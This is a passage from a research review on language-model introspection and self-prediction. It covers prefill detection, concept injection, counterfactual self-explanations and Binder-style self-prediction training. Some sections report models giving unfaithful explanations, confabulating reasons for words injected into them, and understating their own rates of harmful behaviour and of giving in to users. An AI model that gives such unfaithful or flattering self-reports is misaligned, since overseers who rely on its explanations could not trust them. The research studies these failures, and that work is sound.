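Examples can also influence an answer in ways that a model leaves out of its explanation. If option B is correct in every example, a model might choose B again and justify the choice by the content of the question. Turpin and colleagues reported in 2023 that this could happen when the right answer was always in the same position.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) found hardly any such effect in versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. The models answered medical questions after seeing three examples in which the correct answer was always B. When B was wrong in the test question, they chose it only 1% to 2% of the time. Gemini's accuracy fell by 7 percentage points when B was right and rose by 10 when it was wrong, the opposite of what a pull towards B would produce. None of the models' explanations mentioned the answer's position.

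The failure to mention position isn't evidence that the explanations are unfaithful, because position seems to have had little influence on the answers. An experimenter has to show that a cue changed the answer before criticising a model for failing to mention it. The result may also depend on the number of examples, since three may be too few to establish a pattern.

Other cues are less obvious. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) describes a prompt in which a black square marks the right answer in each example but a wrong answer in the test question. In another task, the outcome of every example bet matches its expected value, so a model can learn to judge a bet by whether it paid off. The test question describes a bet whose outcome doesn't match its expected value.

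To measure the influence of such a cue, an experimenter needs to know how the model would have answered without it. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) uses the same question without the cue as its baseline. For the bets, *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* keeps a set of examples but makes the outcomes uncorrelated with the right answers. This is a better comparison than a zero-shot question because removing the examples would also remove the information they give about the format.

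### Controls for a few-shot test

The simplest control for self-prediction is to shuffle the answers among the examples. In the verb test, the prompt would keep the same ten texts and ten verbs but pair them at random. The model could still learn the format and that "is" is more common, but it couldn't learn a reliable rule for matching verbs to texts. If its score stayed as high, the correct pairings hadn't helped. A lower score would show that the pairings mattered, though the false ones might also have misled a model that could otherwise predict itself. Singh and colleagues shuffled before they trained the classifier that produced the labels, so the labels in their prompt were still true.

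When the answers are arbitrary symbols such as 0 and 1, the model may be biased toward one of them. To account for this in their control tasks, Ji-An and colleagues swapped the symbols between the two groups of sentences in half the runs.

Another control is to take the answers in the examples from a different model. The experimenter collects the verbs that model B produces, puts them in the examples, and asks model A to predict B's verbs for new texts. If A predicts B as well as it predicts itself, learning a rule from the examples is enough to explain both scores. The two tasks have the same correct answer whenever both models produce the same verb, so the experimenter should also compare the scores on texts where the verbs differ.

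A model may predict itself better than it predicts another model just because its own verbs are more regular. Suppose model A is right 75% of the time about its own verbs and 68% of the time about model B's. A classifier trained on the same examples, with access only to the text, can test this explanation. If it is right 74% of the time about A's verbs and 67% about B's, the gap comes from the verbs and not from self-knowledge.

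Such a classifier can undermine a claim of privileged access more easily than it can support one. If it matches the model's score, the model didn't need special access to get that score. If the model scores higher, it may only be extracting more information from the input text. For example, a classifier that averages the input embeddings gives the same output for "The key to the cabinets" and "The cabinets to the key", although the subject is singular in one and plural in the other.

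The experimenter should also put the same examples before the object-level prompt. A few-shot test often compares $p(w \mid C)$ with $p(w \mid E, q(C))$, where $E$ is the examples, $C$ is the text and $q(C)$ is the question about the text. A mismatch could mean that the model can't predict itself, or that the examples have changed what it would write. Comparing $p(w \mid E, C)$ with $p(w \mid E, q(C))$ removes this ambiguity, as long as the question is clearly about the text preceded by the examples.

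Using the same examples in both prompts creates a new problem because the model can copy from them both times. If every example contains "were", induction heads could raise the probability of "were" in both the continuation and the answer, and the two would agree without any self-prediction. The experimenter could instead use past-tense sentences that don't contain the word, such as "The books on the shelf fell" and "The dogs by the gate barked". These may still make "were" more likely than "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", but the model can't copy "were" from them. If the continuation and the answer both change from "are" to "were", the experimenter can rule out literal copying, though the model may still have inferred the tense from the examples, as any reader could.

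## What changes when the model is asked again in a fresh context?

The surest way to stop a model from copying its answer is to remove the answer from the text. An experimenter can do this by asking in a *fresh context*, a new run of the model that contains none of the earlier conversation. But this also removes the activations the model computed while producing the answer, which it may still be able to use in the original conversation.

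An experimenter can also use a fresh context without asking anything, by running an edited version of the original prompt and seeing what the model writes. These are the three arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the model has to work with | What it can measure | What it can't measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask in the same conversation, after the answer | The prompt, the answer, and activations from when the model produced it | Whether the model can recognise or explain an output it has just produced | Whether it could have predicted that output, since it can read it |
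| Ask in a fresh context about a quoted prompt | The quotation, and whatever the model has learned about its own habits | Whether the model knows how it tends to continue such a text | Whether it remembers one particular computation |
| Run an edited prompt in a fresh context | The edited prompt only | Whether the edit changes the output | Whether the model knew that it would, unless it made a prediction beforehand |

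Suppose a model gives "are" a higher probability than "were" after "The keys to the cabinet", but the software samples "were". If asked in the same conversation which word it produced, the model can read "were" in the text. In a fresh context, its best answer is "are", which correctly reports the model's tendency even though the earlier run produced "were".

The difference matters more when the model is asked why it wrote "were". In a fresh context, it can only explain why it would generally write "were" in such a place. In the original conversation, it could in principle consult what it computed at the time. Even then, it couldn't explain why the software drew "were" instead of "are", because the draw happened outside the network.

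### What later tokens can still read

Writers on AI-safety forums have disagreed about whether anything from the earlier computation survives. Some hold that the model's inner state disappears after each token, leaving only the token, so a model asked about its previous step has no earlier state to examine. One argument for this view is that a chatbot processes the whole conversation again each time it replies. The software stores some intermediate results, but only to save time, and recomputing them from the text would give the same output.

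The design of the network shows where this goes wrong. Let $h_j^{(\ell)}$ be the list of numbers at position $j$ after layer $\ell$. Leaving out some rescaling and the encoding of word order, an attention head in layer $\ell$ computes its keys and values from what each position held on entering that layer:

$$k_j^{(\ell)} = W_K\, h_j^{(\ell-1)}, \qquad v_j^{(\ell)} = W_V\, h_j^{(\ell-1)}$$

$W_K$ and $W_V$ are grids of numbers that the head learned in training. In a model with 80 layers, a head in layer 61 can read the output of layer 60 at any earlier position. No head reads the output of layer 80, the last layer, so that output affects later text only through the token that the software chooses.

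When a model rereads the conversation, it recreates the same activations at the same positions, apart from small rounding differences, because the activations at each position depend only on the text up to that position. Later positions can then attend to them again. The *KV cache* stores keys and values only so that the software doesn't have to recompute them. *latent introspection and other open source introspection*, a forum post about an experiment of this kind, correctly describes as a misconception the idea that no information from earlier activations reaches later positions.

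Later positions have only limited access to what earlier positions computed. Keys and values are shorter than the lists they come from, so each head passes on only part of what a position held. Information that first appears in layer 60 also can't reach a later position before layer 61, which leaves 20 layers to turn it into a report. Writing more words doesn't help unless the words carry some of that information, because the information is still available only from layer 61 onward in each new forward pass. A model might therefore have access to an early sign of its choice but little chance to describe the final steps. Even where the design makes access possible, training may never have taught the model to use it for self-reports.

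One compromise between the first two arrangements is to put the original prompt first, exactly as it was, and the question after it. The activations at the prompt are then the same as in the original run, whereas quoting the prompt inside a question changes them because different words come before it. The forward pass that chose "are" ran at the word "cabinet", so everything that later heads could have read from that pass is still there, but the word "are" is not there to copy. This is easiest with plain text. In a chat, the experimenter would need to put something in place of the missing reply, and the model might react to that.

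### Disowning a word

Another approach keeps a word in the reply, but the experimenter chooses it instead of the model. Developers and users can sometimes *prefill* a chatbot's reply, writing the beginning themselves for the model to continue. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He then prefilled the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked in the next turn whether the model had meant to say it or it was an accident. The models typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

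A model could reach this answer by estimating afresh, from the text, how likely it was to say "bread", or by comparing "bread" with an earlier prediction still present in its activations. To test whether earlier activations mattered, Lindsey used *concept injection*. He recorded a model's activations just before it replied to a request to talk about bread, subtracted the average for 100 other words, and added the result to the activations at the original sentence. Although the text was unchanged, Claude Opus 4.1 now tended to accept "bread" as its own choice.

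Lindsey repeated this with 50 random pairs of sentence and word, in three conditions: no injection, injection of the matching concept, and injection of a concept unrelated to the word. The unrelated concept was a check on whether any injection would have the same effect. Injecting the matching concept made Opus 4.1 disown the word significantly less often, with the largest effect slightly past the middle of the network. Injecting the same concept after the reply, during the question about whether the word was an accident, had no similar effect. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest reductions of the models he tested, and many of the others showed some.

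The deceived model's answer to "Did you mean to say that?" depended on earlier activations, but in Lindsey's published examples the model answered "Why?" by making up a reason for a word it had never chosen. In one example it stated the reason confidently, and in the other it began to explain but backed off because the explanation was so strange.

It is less clear that the model was consulting a stored prediction. Adding "bread" to the activations at the sentence may have led the model to treat the sentence as related to bread. If it then worked out afresh what it would have said, "bread" would seem a likely answer. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the sentence correctly, so the injection hadn't overwritten the words. But he notes that the model could be using anything from the raw input to a late-layer representation of what it was about to say.

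In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) avoided artificial vectors by swapping keys and values that Llama-3.1-70B had computed from real prompts. They told the model to answer a prompt and then report whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer. One prompt was "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", with a reply that began "Haggis is". In the five subject areas where short prefills were reliably detectable, the model gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99.

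They then replaced the stored keys and values at the user's message with those from a prompt that asked the model to describe haggis. The probability of "prefilled" fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements. A swap also caused the opposite mistake in all eight areas they tried, making the model report a prefill when it had freely chosen the topic, although in some areas the swap had to start at the right moment. The swap could work even when they made it after the answer, just before the model judged it. Since this left the answer and its activations unchanged, the verdict must have depended on the keys and values the model read at the user's message.

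G. and Lindsey conclude that the model stores its intended topic at the user's message and compares the answer with it. A weakness of their swap is that the second prompt contains the word "haggis", so its keys and values carry the request as well as any intention. The model may only have been checking whether the answer fitted the question, and the question it could read after the swap was about haggis. A better test would swap between two prompts that name no food but lead the model to different foods.

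In the same study, G. and Lindsey found another way a model could spot a prefill without remembering anything. They had five instruction-tuned models answer the same 20 prompts, then read their own and each other's answers. As the models read, they measured the *entropy* of the models' next-token distributions, which is low when a model is confident about what comes next. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The difference was nearly zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and 0.1 to 0.4 nats (units of entropy based on natural logarithms) in models with about 70 billion. A model can therefore react differently to its own writing because of how the text reads, even in a new run.

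This reaction doesn't seem to produce the stated verdict, though. When G. and Lindsey applied only the part of the swap along the directions representing surprise and entropy, the verdict stayed the same. The remaining part had the full effect. A model may therefore react to its own text while writing it but use different information when asked about it.

### Noticing an injected concept

In his best-known experiment, Lindsey asks the model directly about its activations. He tells it that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half the trials, then asks whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. At the best layer and injection strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. None of the standard Claude models claimed to notice anything in 100 trials without an injection.

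Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept. Otherwise the model could have inferred the injection from its own text, as any reader could, by noticing that it kept writing about aquariums, for example. The wording of the question also mattered. When he asked Opus 4.1 whether it was "experiencing anything unusual", without explaining the setup, injection raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 replies seemed to reflect the injected concept.

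Singh and colleagues object that in this design "my activations have been altered" and "something about my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. They added a condition they call *gaslight*, in which the researcher leaves the activations alone and tells the model in the prompt that it is obsessed with a concept and relates everything to it. They used openly released models because outsiders can't alter the activations of the Claude models that Lindsey tested.

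Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when they could answer only "injection" or "no injection". They raised very few false alarms on ordinary trials and made a fair number of correct detections, but they also labelled gaslight trials as injections. Singh and colleagues then added a third option, a manipulation of the text. Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" disproportionately often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B largely reproduced the original result with two options but failed with three. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported any intervention.

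The failure with three options is more damaging than the failure with two. When the model can choose only between "injection" and "no injection", calling a gaslight trial an injection is an understandable mistake, because the instruction does push the activations towards a concept and neither answer lets the model attribute that push to the text. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor might represent its state correctly without knowing what caused it. They therefore conclude only that success in the original test doesn't show that a model tracks interventions on its activations, because a general sensitivity to irregularity would be enough to pass.

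Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, asked what such a sensitivity could tell the model. They injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models and separated two things that Lindsey had required together, noticing an injection and naming its concept. The ranges below cover the different layers at which they injected, and leave out incoherent replies:

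| Model | Noticed an injection | Named the right concept | False alarms without injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6–53.9% | 1.3–13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% | 0 of 50 |

The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concepts. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those guesses (74.8%) were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect that something is unusual and then fill in a default answer, much as people in Nisbett and Wilson's account supply a plausible cause.

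Two further experiments support the separation. In one, the researchers stopped injecting the concept at the end of the user's message instead of continuing throughout the reply. Qwen then named the right concept far less often, which suggests that many correct names had come from the injection pushing the model to write the word. In the other, they replaced the model's earlier "Ok." with the concept, such as "Bread." In Qwen this raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. Without an injection, the odd word never caused a false alarm, so these models didn't treat every oddity in the text as an injection. The gaslight instruction may therefore have misled Singh and colleagues' models because its effect on the activations is closer to that of an injection.

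Part of the detection rate also came from a tendency to say yes. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to claim that a different model had received an injection as to claim that it had received one itself. At one of the better layers, with a strong injection, it still said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% of coherent replies it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes to the original question more often than to these, so Lederman and Mahowald think that some real detection remains. A "no" can also be misleading, because when the models denied an injection, the odds of "yes" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, and then fell in the last layers.

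*Latent Introspection* (2026) comes closer to testing memory. It injects a concept into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model during an earlier part of the conversation and removes the injection before asking about it. The only remaining trace is in the stored keys and values, so the model has to find the concept by attending to earlier positions. The study also asks control questions with obvious answers, in case the injection makes the model agree with everything. Lederman and Mahowald worry that in studies like this, a lingering effect of the injection can make a concept more probable even if the model has not recognised anything.

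This evidence is of limited help in explaining why a model wrote "are", because a mechanism that only detects anomalies would not detect an ordinary prediction.

### Predicting what would flip the answer

An experimenter can avoid the question of memory by asking for a claim that can be tested in a fresh context. The model gives an answer and then states how the input would have to change for it to give a different one. This statement is called a *self-generated counterfactual explanation*. The experimenter then runs the changed input in a fresh context and checks whether the answer changes as the model predicted.

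Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters on six datasets, covering decisions about people, sentiment, mathematics and the logical relation between two sentences. In one of their examples, a Llama model solves a problem about a box of sweets. The box starts at 2 pounds, triples in weight, gains 2 pounds and doubles, which makes 16. The researchers ask the model to revise the problem so that its answer will be 25, and it changes the starting weight to 3 pounds. The correct answer to the new problem is 22. In a fresh context, the model answers 26. (A starting weight of 3.5 pounds would have given 25.)

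The model in the example makes an arithmetic error and a self-prediction error, but only the self-prediction error matters for this test. If the model had answered 25 to the revised problem, its explanation would have been valid even though 25 is the wrong answer. Most models could produce a revised input on request, but on the mathematics problems most of them reached the target answer less than 10% of the time.

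Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also ran the revised inputs with the original answer and the request for a revision still in the context. This often changed the results substantially. On one dataset, the 70-billion-parameter Llama's revisions reached the target 67% of the time in a fresh context and 99% with the earlier conversation present. For a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, the figures were 53% and 99%. The earlier conversation contains the target answer, so the models could have repeated it. On another dataset, the same Llama fell from 90% to 77% with the earlier conversation present, which copying can't explain. In both cases, the earlier conversation affected an answer that should have depended only on the revised input.

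A model can score well in a fresh context without knowing what drove its first answer. If it has labelled a film review as positive, it can replace the whole review with "I hated every minute", and the label will almost certainly flip. A useful explanation has to make a small change. Suppose a model predicts a high risk of heart disease for a patient with a systolic blood pressure of 135 and would switch to low risk at 120 or below (invented figures). The explanation "if it were 80" is valid but gives little information about where the prediction changes. "If it were 130" seems more informative, but it is false because the model would still predict high risk.

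The smallest effective change to ordinary text is hard to find. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) avoids this problem by describing each case with a few numbers or categories. The researchers can then collect a model's answer for every case beforehand and look up the nearest case with a different answer. They tested seven models on three such datasets. When the models could make any change they liked, their explanations for income predictions were valid 97.14% of the time on average. When the prompt asked for the smallest change that would work, validity fell to 36.30%. Across all models and datasets, the models found the exact smallest change only 14.9% of the time.

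The models usually made changes that were too small. OpenAI's o3, which is trained to reason at length before answering, made valid changes only about 40% of the time, though these were close to the smallest possible. More capable models did not do clearly better, and extra reasoning didn't seem to help.

Some of these failures may come from difficulty searching for the right edit rather than a lack of self-knowledge. A model could correctly predict its answer to any single case and still fail to find, among hundreds, the closest one that changes its answer. However, prompting the models to list candidate changes and consider how they would respond to each made almost no difference, which counts against this explanation. A simpler test would be to show the model one edited case and ask whether its answer would change, using equal numbers of edits that do and don't change it.

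*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) scores ten Llama and Qwen models on whether an edit flips the model's own prediction, how close the edited text stays to the original, and how much the changed words overlap with those that human annotators marked as important. It makes sense to keep the last score separate because a model could change exactly the words a person would pick and still give the same answer. Its explanation would then describe how people judge the text.

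The method can easily be applied to a single token. After a model has continued "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", the experimenter can ask it for the smallest change to the text that would make it write "is", then test that change in a new run. The experimenter should also re-run the original text, since sampling can change the word without any edit. But the model could propose replacing "keys" with "key" just from knowing English. A more revealing question is whether changing "cabinet" to "cabinets" in "The key to the cabinet" would make the model more likely to write "are". The correct verb is still singular, so a model that relied on grammar to answer would say no, and would be wrong if the probability did rise.

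## Can a model predict itself better than an outsider can?

A model might correctly say that changing "cabinet" to "cabinets" would make it more likely to write "are". It could have used information about itself. But it could also have reasoned as an outsider could, by knowing that writers sometimes match a verb to the nearest noun and guessing that a model trained on their sentences would do the same.

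Binder and colleagues found a case in which an outsider did just as well. They fine-tuned Llama 70B to predict whether it would change its answer when the user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 50% for always giving the more common answer. When they trained GPT-4o in the same way to predict Llama's behaviour, it was right 76.5% of the time. Llama's accuracy therefore doesn't show that it knew anything about itself that an outsider couldn't learn.

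A model has *privileged access* to a fact about itself if it can use information about the fact that is unavailable to an outside observer with the same evidence. Binder and colleagues define introspection as reporting such a fact correctly when a stronger model that has the first model's training data fails to report it in answer to the same question. A model that correctly says it is GPT-4o probably isn't introspecting by this definition, because its developer is likely to have put the name in its training data or its prompt. Correctly reporting that it is bad at three-digit multiplication might count as introspection, unless its training included so many corrections of its answers that another model could have drawn the same conclusion.

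This definition rules out some sources of a correct report but doesn't specify how the model arrived at the report. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, also require grounding, as Lindsey does, which means that the process described must have caused the report. They suggest that some untrained models' reports match the models' choices only because common sense shapes both.

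### Training a model to predict itself

In their main experiment, Binder and colleagues collected a model's answers to thousands of prompts, then fine-tuned the model on about 30,000 questions about those answers. The training prompts asked for things like the next country in a list, the end of a Wikipedia sentence or a choice between making money and treating customers fairly. The test used other kinds of prompt, such as lists of animals and sentences from stories.

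The model had to predict the same properties of its answers in training and testing. These included the first, second or third character or word, whether a number was even, and whether a choice fitted a description such as "wealth-seeking". The test therefore shows whether self-prediction carries over to new subjects, but not whether it carries over to new kinds of question.

To create the outsider, they trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples about the first model. The first model's fine-tuning had slightly changed its behaviour, so the second model learned from the answers it gave afterwards. These are the average accuracies on the new kinds of prompt:

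| Model being predicted | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

GPT-4o was generally more capable than Llama, but it predicted Llama much less accurately than Llama predicted itself. General ability therefore doesn't explain Llama's advantage, and neither does Llama being easy to predict, because GPT-4o would then have predicted it well too. If each score were just the predictor's ability plus the target's predictability, the two self-prediction scores would have the same total as the two cross-prediction scores. Instead, the self-prediction scores total 97.9 points and the cross-prediction scores 68.4.

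More training data didn't close the gap. In a separate analysis, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. Its accuracy at predicting GPT-4, an older model from the same company, levelled off at 36.2%, while GPT-4 predicted itself with 49.6% accuracy. The weaker GPT-3.5 predicted itself only 0.8 points better than its outside predictors did.

One possible weakness is that the training questions addressed the outsider as "you" even though the right answers came from another model. GPT-4o had to learn to answer "What would be the second character of your response?" with a fact about Llama. Binder and colleagues expected tens of thousands of examples to be enough to teach it this, and their early experiments supported that.

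The study also tested whether models could predict the probabilities of their own answers. During training, the models saw only the most likely answer to each prompt, not its probability. For the second character of an animal's name, self-prediction training still reduced the mean absolute deviation between Llama's predicted and actual probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7, while cross-prediction training reduced it only to 21.3. This is some of the study's best evidence, because the training examples didn't include the probabilities that the model had to predict. However, Llama showed no clear gain over cross-prediction when the question was about an ethical stance or whether its answer was in a given set.

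### When the behaviour changes

A model could also predict itself from memorised facts about its habits. To test this, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that they had trained to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary questions with answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of them about self-prediction. In one illustration, the model continued the list "France, Japan, Portugal" with "Somalia" before this fine-tuning and "China" after it, so the right answer to a question about the second character of its continuation changed from "o" to "h".

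On prompts where the behaviour had changed, the new model's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The new behaviour might have been easier to guess, so a second comparison used prompts on which always giving the most common answer would work equally well for both versions. The new model still predicted its new behaviour better than its old behaviour.

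This makes a fixed list of memorised habits an unlikely explanation. But the experiment didn't compare the model with an outsider, so the conclusion rests on the assumption that another model couldn't have worked out the new answers from the same 1,000 examples. Binder and colleagues call the result indirect evidence. They also noticed that training on more of Claude's answers made the model lose its ability to predict itself.

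### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues propose that a model could predict the second character of a word it hasn't written through *self-simulation*. When asked about "Near the summits of Mount", the model would first compute its own continuation, "Fuji", in a middle layer. Later layers would then extract the "u", and the model would output only that letter.

Self-simulation would give a model an advantage because the same parameters produce both the simulated answer and the real one. GPT-4o's layers would tend to compute GPT-4o's continuation, which is of limited use for predicting Llama's. The predicted probabilities also match the actual ones well, which suggests that a model may simulate several possible answers instead of just the most likely one.

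It would also explain some of the failures. The models couldn't beat the most-common-answer baseline when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a response. These properties depend on many tokens, and a model that has to answer immediately has little computation available to simulate those tokens.

The mechanism remains a hypothesis, because Binder and colleagues tested only behaviour. With an open model, a researcher could check whether the middle layers represent "Fuji" while the model answers the question about the word's second character. If the hypothesis is right, replacing that representation with one for "Everest" should change the answer from "u" to "v".

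An experiment by Naphade and colleagues suggests how self-simulation might arise without special training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 questions to produce arbitrary labels as the first or second word of its answers. The model then got better at naming those labels when asked what its first or second word would be, although they hadn't trained it on that kind of question. Training a model to answer a prompt in a certain way can therefore also help it predict that answer. But the labels were in the training data, so an outsider with the same data could have learned them, and the result wouldn't count as introspection under the definition above.

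### Comparing a model with its relatives

A model's answers about itself may resemble its behaviour simply because the same training shaped both. A near-copy of the model would then give similar answers and predict it about as well, without access to its activations. Llama 70B and GPT-4o differ much more than near-copies would, so Song and colleagues argue that the gap between self-prediction and cross-prediction could reflect those differences.

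Their study controls for this with 21 open models, some of them very closely related. Several versions of OLMo, for example, were trained on the same data in a different order. The researchers compared each model's answers with its own probabilities and with every other model's, using the direct and metalinguistic preferences defined earlier. They measured the similarity of two models by correlating their direct preferences. They reasoned that if a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than this similarity alone would predict. They didn't fine-tune any of the models.

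In the first experiment, on grammar, kappa between the direct and the asked answers was only about 0.25. Low agreement doesn't rule out privileged access, because a model's answers could match its own probabilities poorly but still better than they match another model's. To test for this, Song and colleagues used 294 pairs of sentences on which at least 5% of the models disagreed. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of closely related models. The correlation never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model.

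Word prediction might be an easier test of self-knowledge because these models were originally trained to do it. On two of the four sets of texts described earlier, the Wikipedia and news items, nearly all the models preferred the original word by either method. The nonsense sentences and random strings of words therefore left more room for differences between models.

Two of the results bear most directly on privileged access. The OLMo columns in this table compare a model's answers with the probabilities of other OLMo models and then with its own. The last column covers all 21 models and shows how much higher the correlation was for pairs from different families than for a model paired with itself, after adjusting for similarity:

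| Texts | OLMo, correlation with other OLMo models | OLMo, extra correlation with itself | Different families compared with self, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.354 | +0.007 | +0.048 |
| News | 0.395 | +0.003 | +0.070 |
| Nonsense sentences | 0.155 | +0.006 | +0.079 |
| Random words | 0.180 | +0.008 | +0.089 |

None of the OLMo models' tiny advantages for themselves was statistically significant. All four figures in the last column are significantly positive, whereas privileged access should have made them negative. When Song and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the largest models, they again found no advantage for self. Larger models' answers better matched both their own probabilities and those of other models.

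A model's similarity to itself is always exactly 1, and no pair of unrelated models reaches that value. The comparison therefore depends on extending a straight line beyond the data for unrelated pairs, so the positive figures don't mean that a model predicts unrelated models better than itself.

The test also has a blind spot. Suppose that model A's answers really did come from its own preferences, with some unrelated errors added. For any other model B, the expected correlation would be

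$$r(\text{Meta}_A, \text{Direct}_B) = r(\text{Meta}_A, \text{Direct}_A) \times r(\text{Direct}_A, \text{Direct}_B)$$

If A's answers correlated at 0.35 with its own preferences, and those preferences correlated at 0.95 with a sibling's (invented figures), the answers would correlate at about 0.33 with the sibling's preferences. An advantage for self of less than 0.02 would be hard to detect with only a few siblings. The formula also puts the model itself on a straight line with its siblings, so the analysis would find no extra jump for self. A noisy but genuine self-report could therefore go unnoticed. The actual results don't fit this picture well either, because the models' correlations with themselves were below the line.

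The wording of the questions may matter too. In the word-prediction experiment, Song and colleagues asked what "you" would be more likely to produce in only two of the six prompts. In the others, they asked only which word or sentence was better or more likely, as Hu and Levy did. They averaged the correlations over the prompts, which would have diluted an advantage limited to the questions about "you".

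### Introspect-Bench

Naphade and colleagues found an advantage for self-prediction in models without special training. On the tasks in Introspect-Bench, a model's score at predicting itself was generally higher than the average score of other models at predicting it (p = 0.021).

This is weaker evidence than the result from Binder and colleagues, because nobody trained the other models on the target's answers. If one model usually begins with "Certainly" and another with "The", each might predict its own opening correctly and the other's wrongly. Each could do this using only general patterns of how chatbots talk, learned in its own training. The comparison doesn't control for similarity between models, so it can't distinguish this from privileged access.

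Llama 3.3 70B had the best score for naming the k-th word of an answer without written reasoning, the 60.4% mentioned earlier. The appendix by Naphade and colleagues lists the first three words instead of the first ten, so this score may come only from the opening words of replies, which are often conventional.

In another task, a model had to predict which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning at length. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. However, an outsider might also know how reasoning tends to change a chatbot's moral judgements.

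To explain such predictions, the researchers examined Qwen3-32B and found that its attention in one layer was more spread out when it predicted its later choice than when it simply answered. They call this *attention diffusion*. They contradict this finding when they write that the prediction runs need to have lower entropy, because attention that is more spread out has higher entropy. Four equal weights, for example, have an entropy of 1.39 nats, while weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of about 0.17. "Lower" may be a slip, since they describe measuring higher entropy in the prediction runs. Transferring the attention pattern from one kind of run to the other accounted for only 23.9% of the shift in the model's preference, so most of the effect has some other cause.

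### Predicting tendencies instead of single answers

People who question a model about its safety usually want to know how it tends to behave, such as how often it would lie under pressure, rather than the second letter of its next reply. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested models' predictions of their own tendencies, using nine sets of behavioural tests and 12 models, with reasoning and non-reasoning versions counted separately.

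Each test set contains many conditions. In the one on giving in to users, a condition is a school or university subject, and the researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in that subject when the user disagreed. The model then had to predict its rate for each subject. A high correlation between the predicted and measured rates means that it knew where it was more likely to give in. These are the average correlations:

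| What the predictor could see | Model predicting itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16, same model asked about AI agents in general |
| The model's record in other conditions | 0.19 | 0.28, outside model with the same record |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28, same model asked about AI agents in general |

The outside model in the middle row was Claude Sonnet 4, and Blandfort and Pawar told it which model it was predicting. Its advantage was statistically significant, with a 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.19. Some of that advantage could be due to greater ability, because several of the 12 models were much smaller. But it is harder to explain by ability why the models were also no better at using their own records than at using another model's.

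The difference between the two correlations in the bottom row is small enough to be chance. A model's predictions were no worse when the question was about AI agents in general instead of itself. The average of other models' predictions about themselves did even better, with a correlation of 0.35. That comparison favours the other models, because averaging several predictions cancels some of their errors. A fairer comparison matches each model's predictions with its own behaviour, which gave a correlation of 0.27, and then with the other models' behaviour, which gave 0.25.

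A model can't show special knowledge of itself where all models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar estimated that only about 4% of the reliable variation in their capability test was specific to individual models, because the models mostly scored low on the same subjects. In some tests of how models follow rules while acting for a user, the share reached 97%. Self-knowledge could have helped more in those tests, but the models' predictions were still weak. The tests involved long interactions, though, which are hard for anyone to forecast.

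Models that had only a description of the situation predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general.

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models in the same way as Binder and colleagues, with 30,000 questions about single answers. On new categories, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 43.2%. The correlation between its predicted and actual tendencies rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. The other three models also became more accurate with little change in this correlation. Blandfort and Pawar did not compare the trained models with outsiders trained on the same answers. Their results therefore confirm that models can learn to predict their own single answers, but don't show that privileged access is responsible.

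Their explanation, a hypothesis they did not test on the models' activations, is close to self-simulation. A model may already represent its next answer while it processes a prompt, and fine-tuning can teach it to report something about that representation. But no single forward pass contains the rate at which the model gives in to users across hundreds of conversations, so the model would have to learn that rate as a fact to report it.

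### Why the results differ

Fine-tuning accounts for part of the disagreement. Binder and colleagues found near-baseline scores before fine-tuning, which agrees fairly well with the null result from Song and colleagues, who didn't fine-tune their models. A model could have the information it needs to predict itself but use it only after training.

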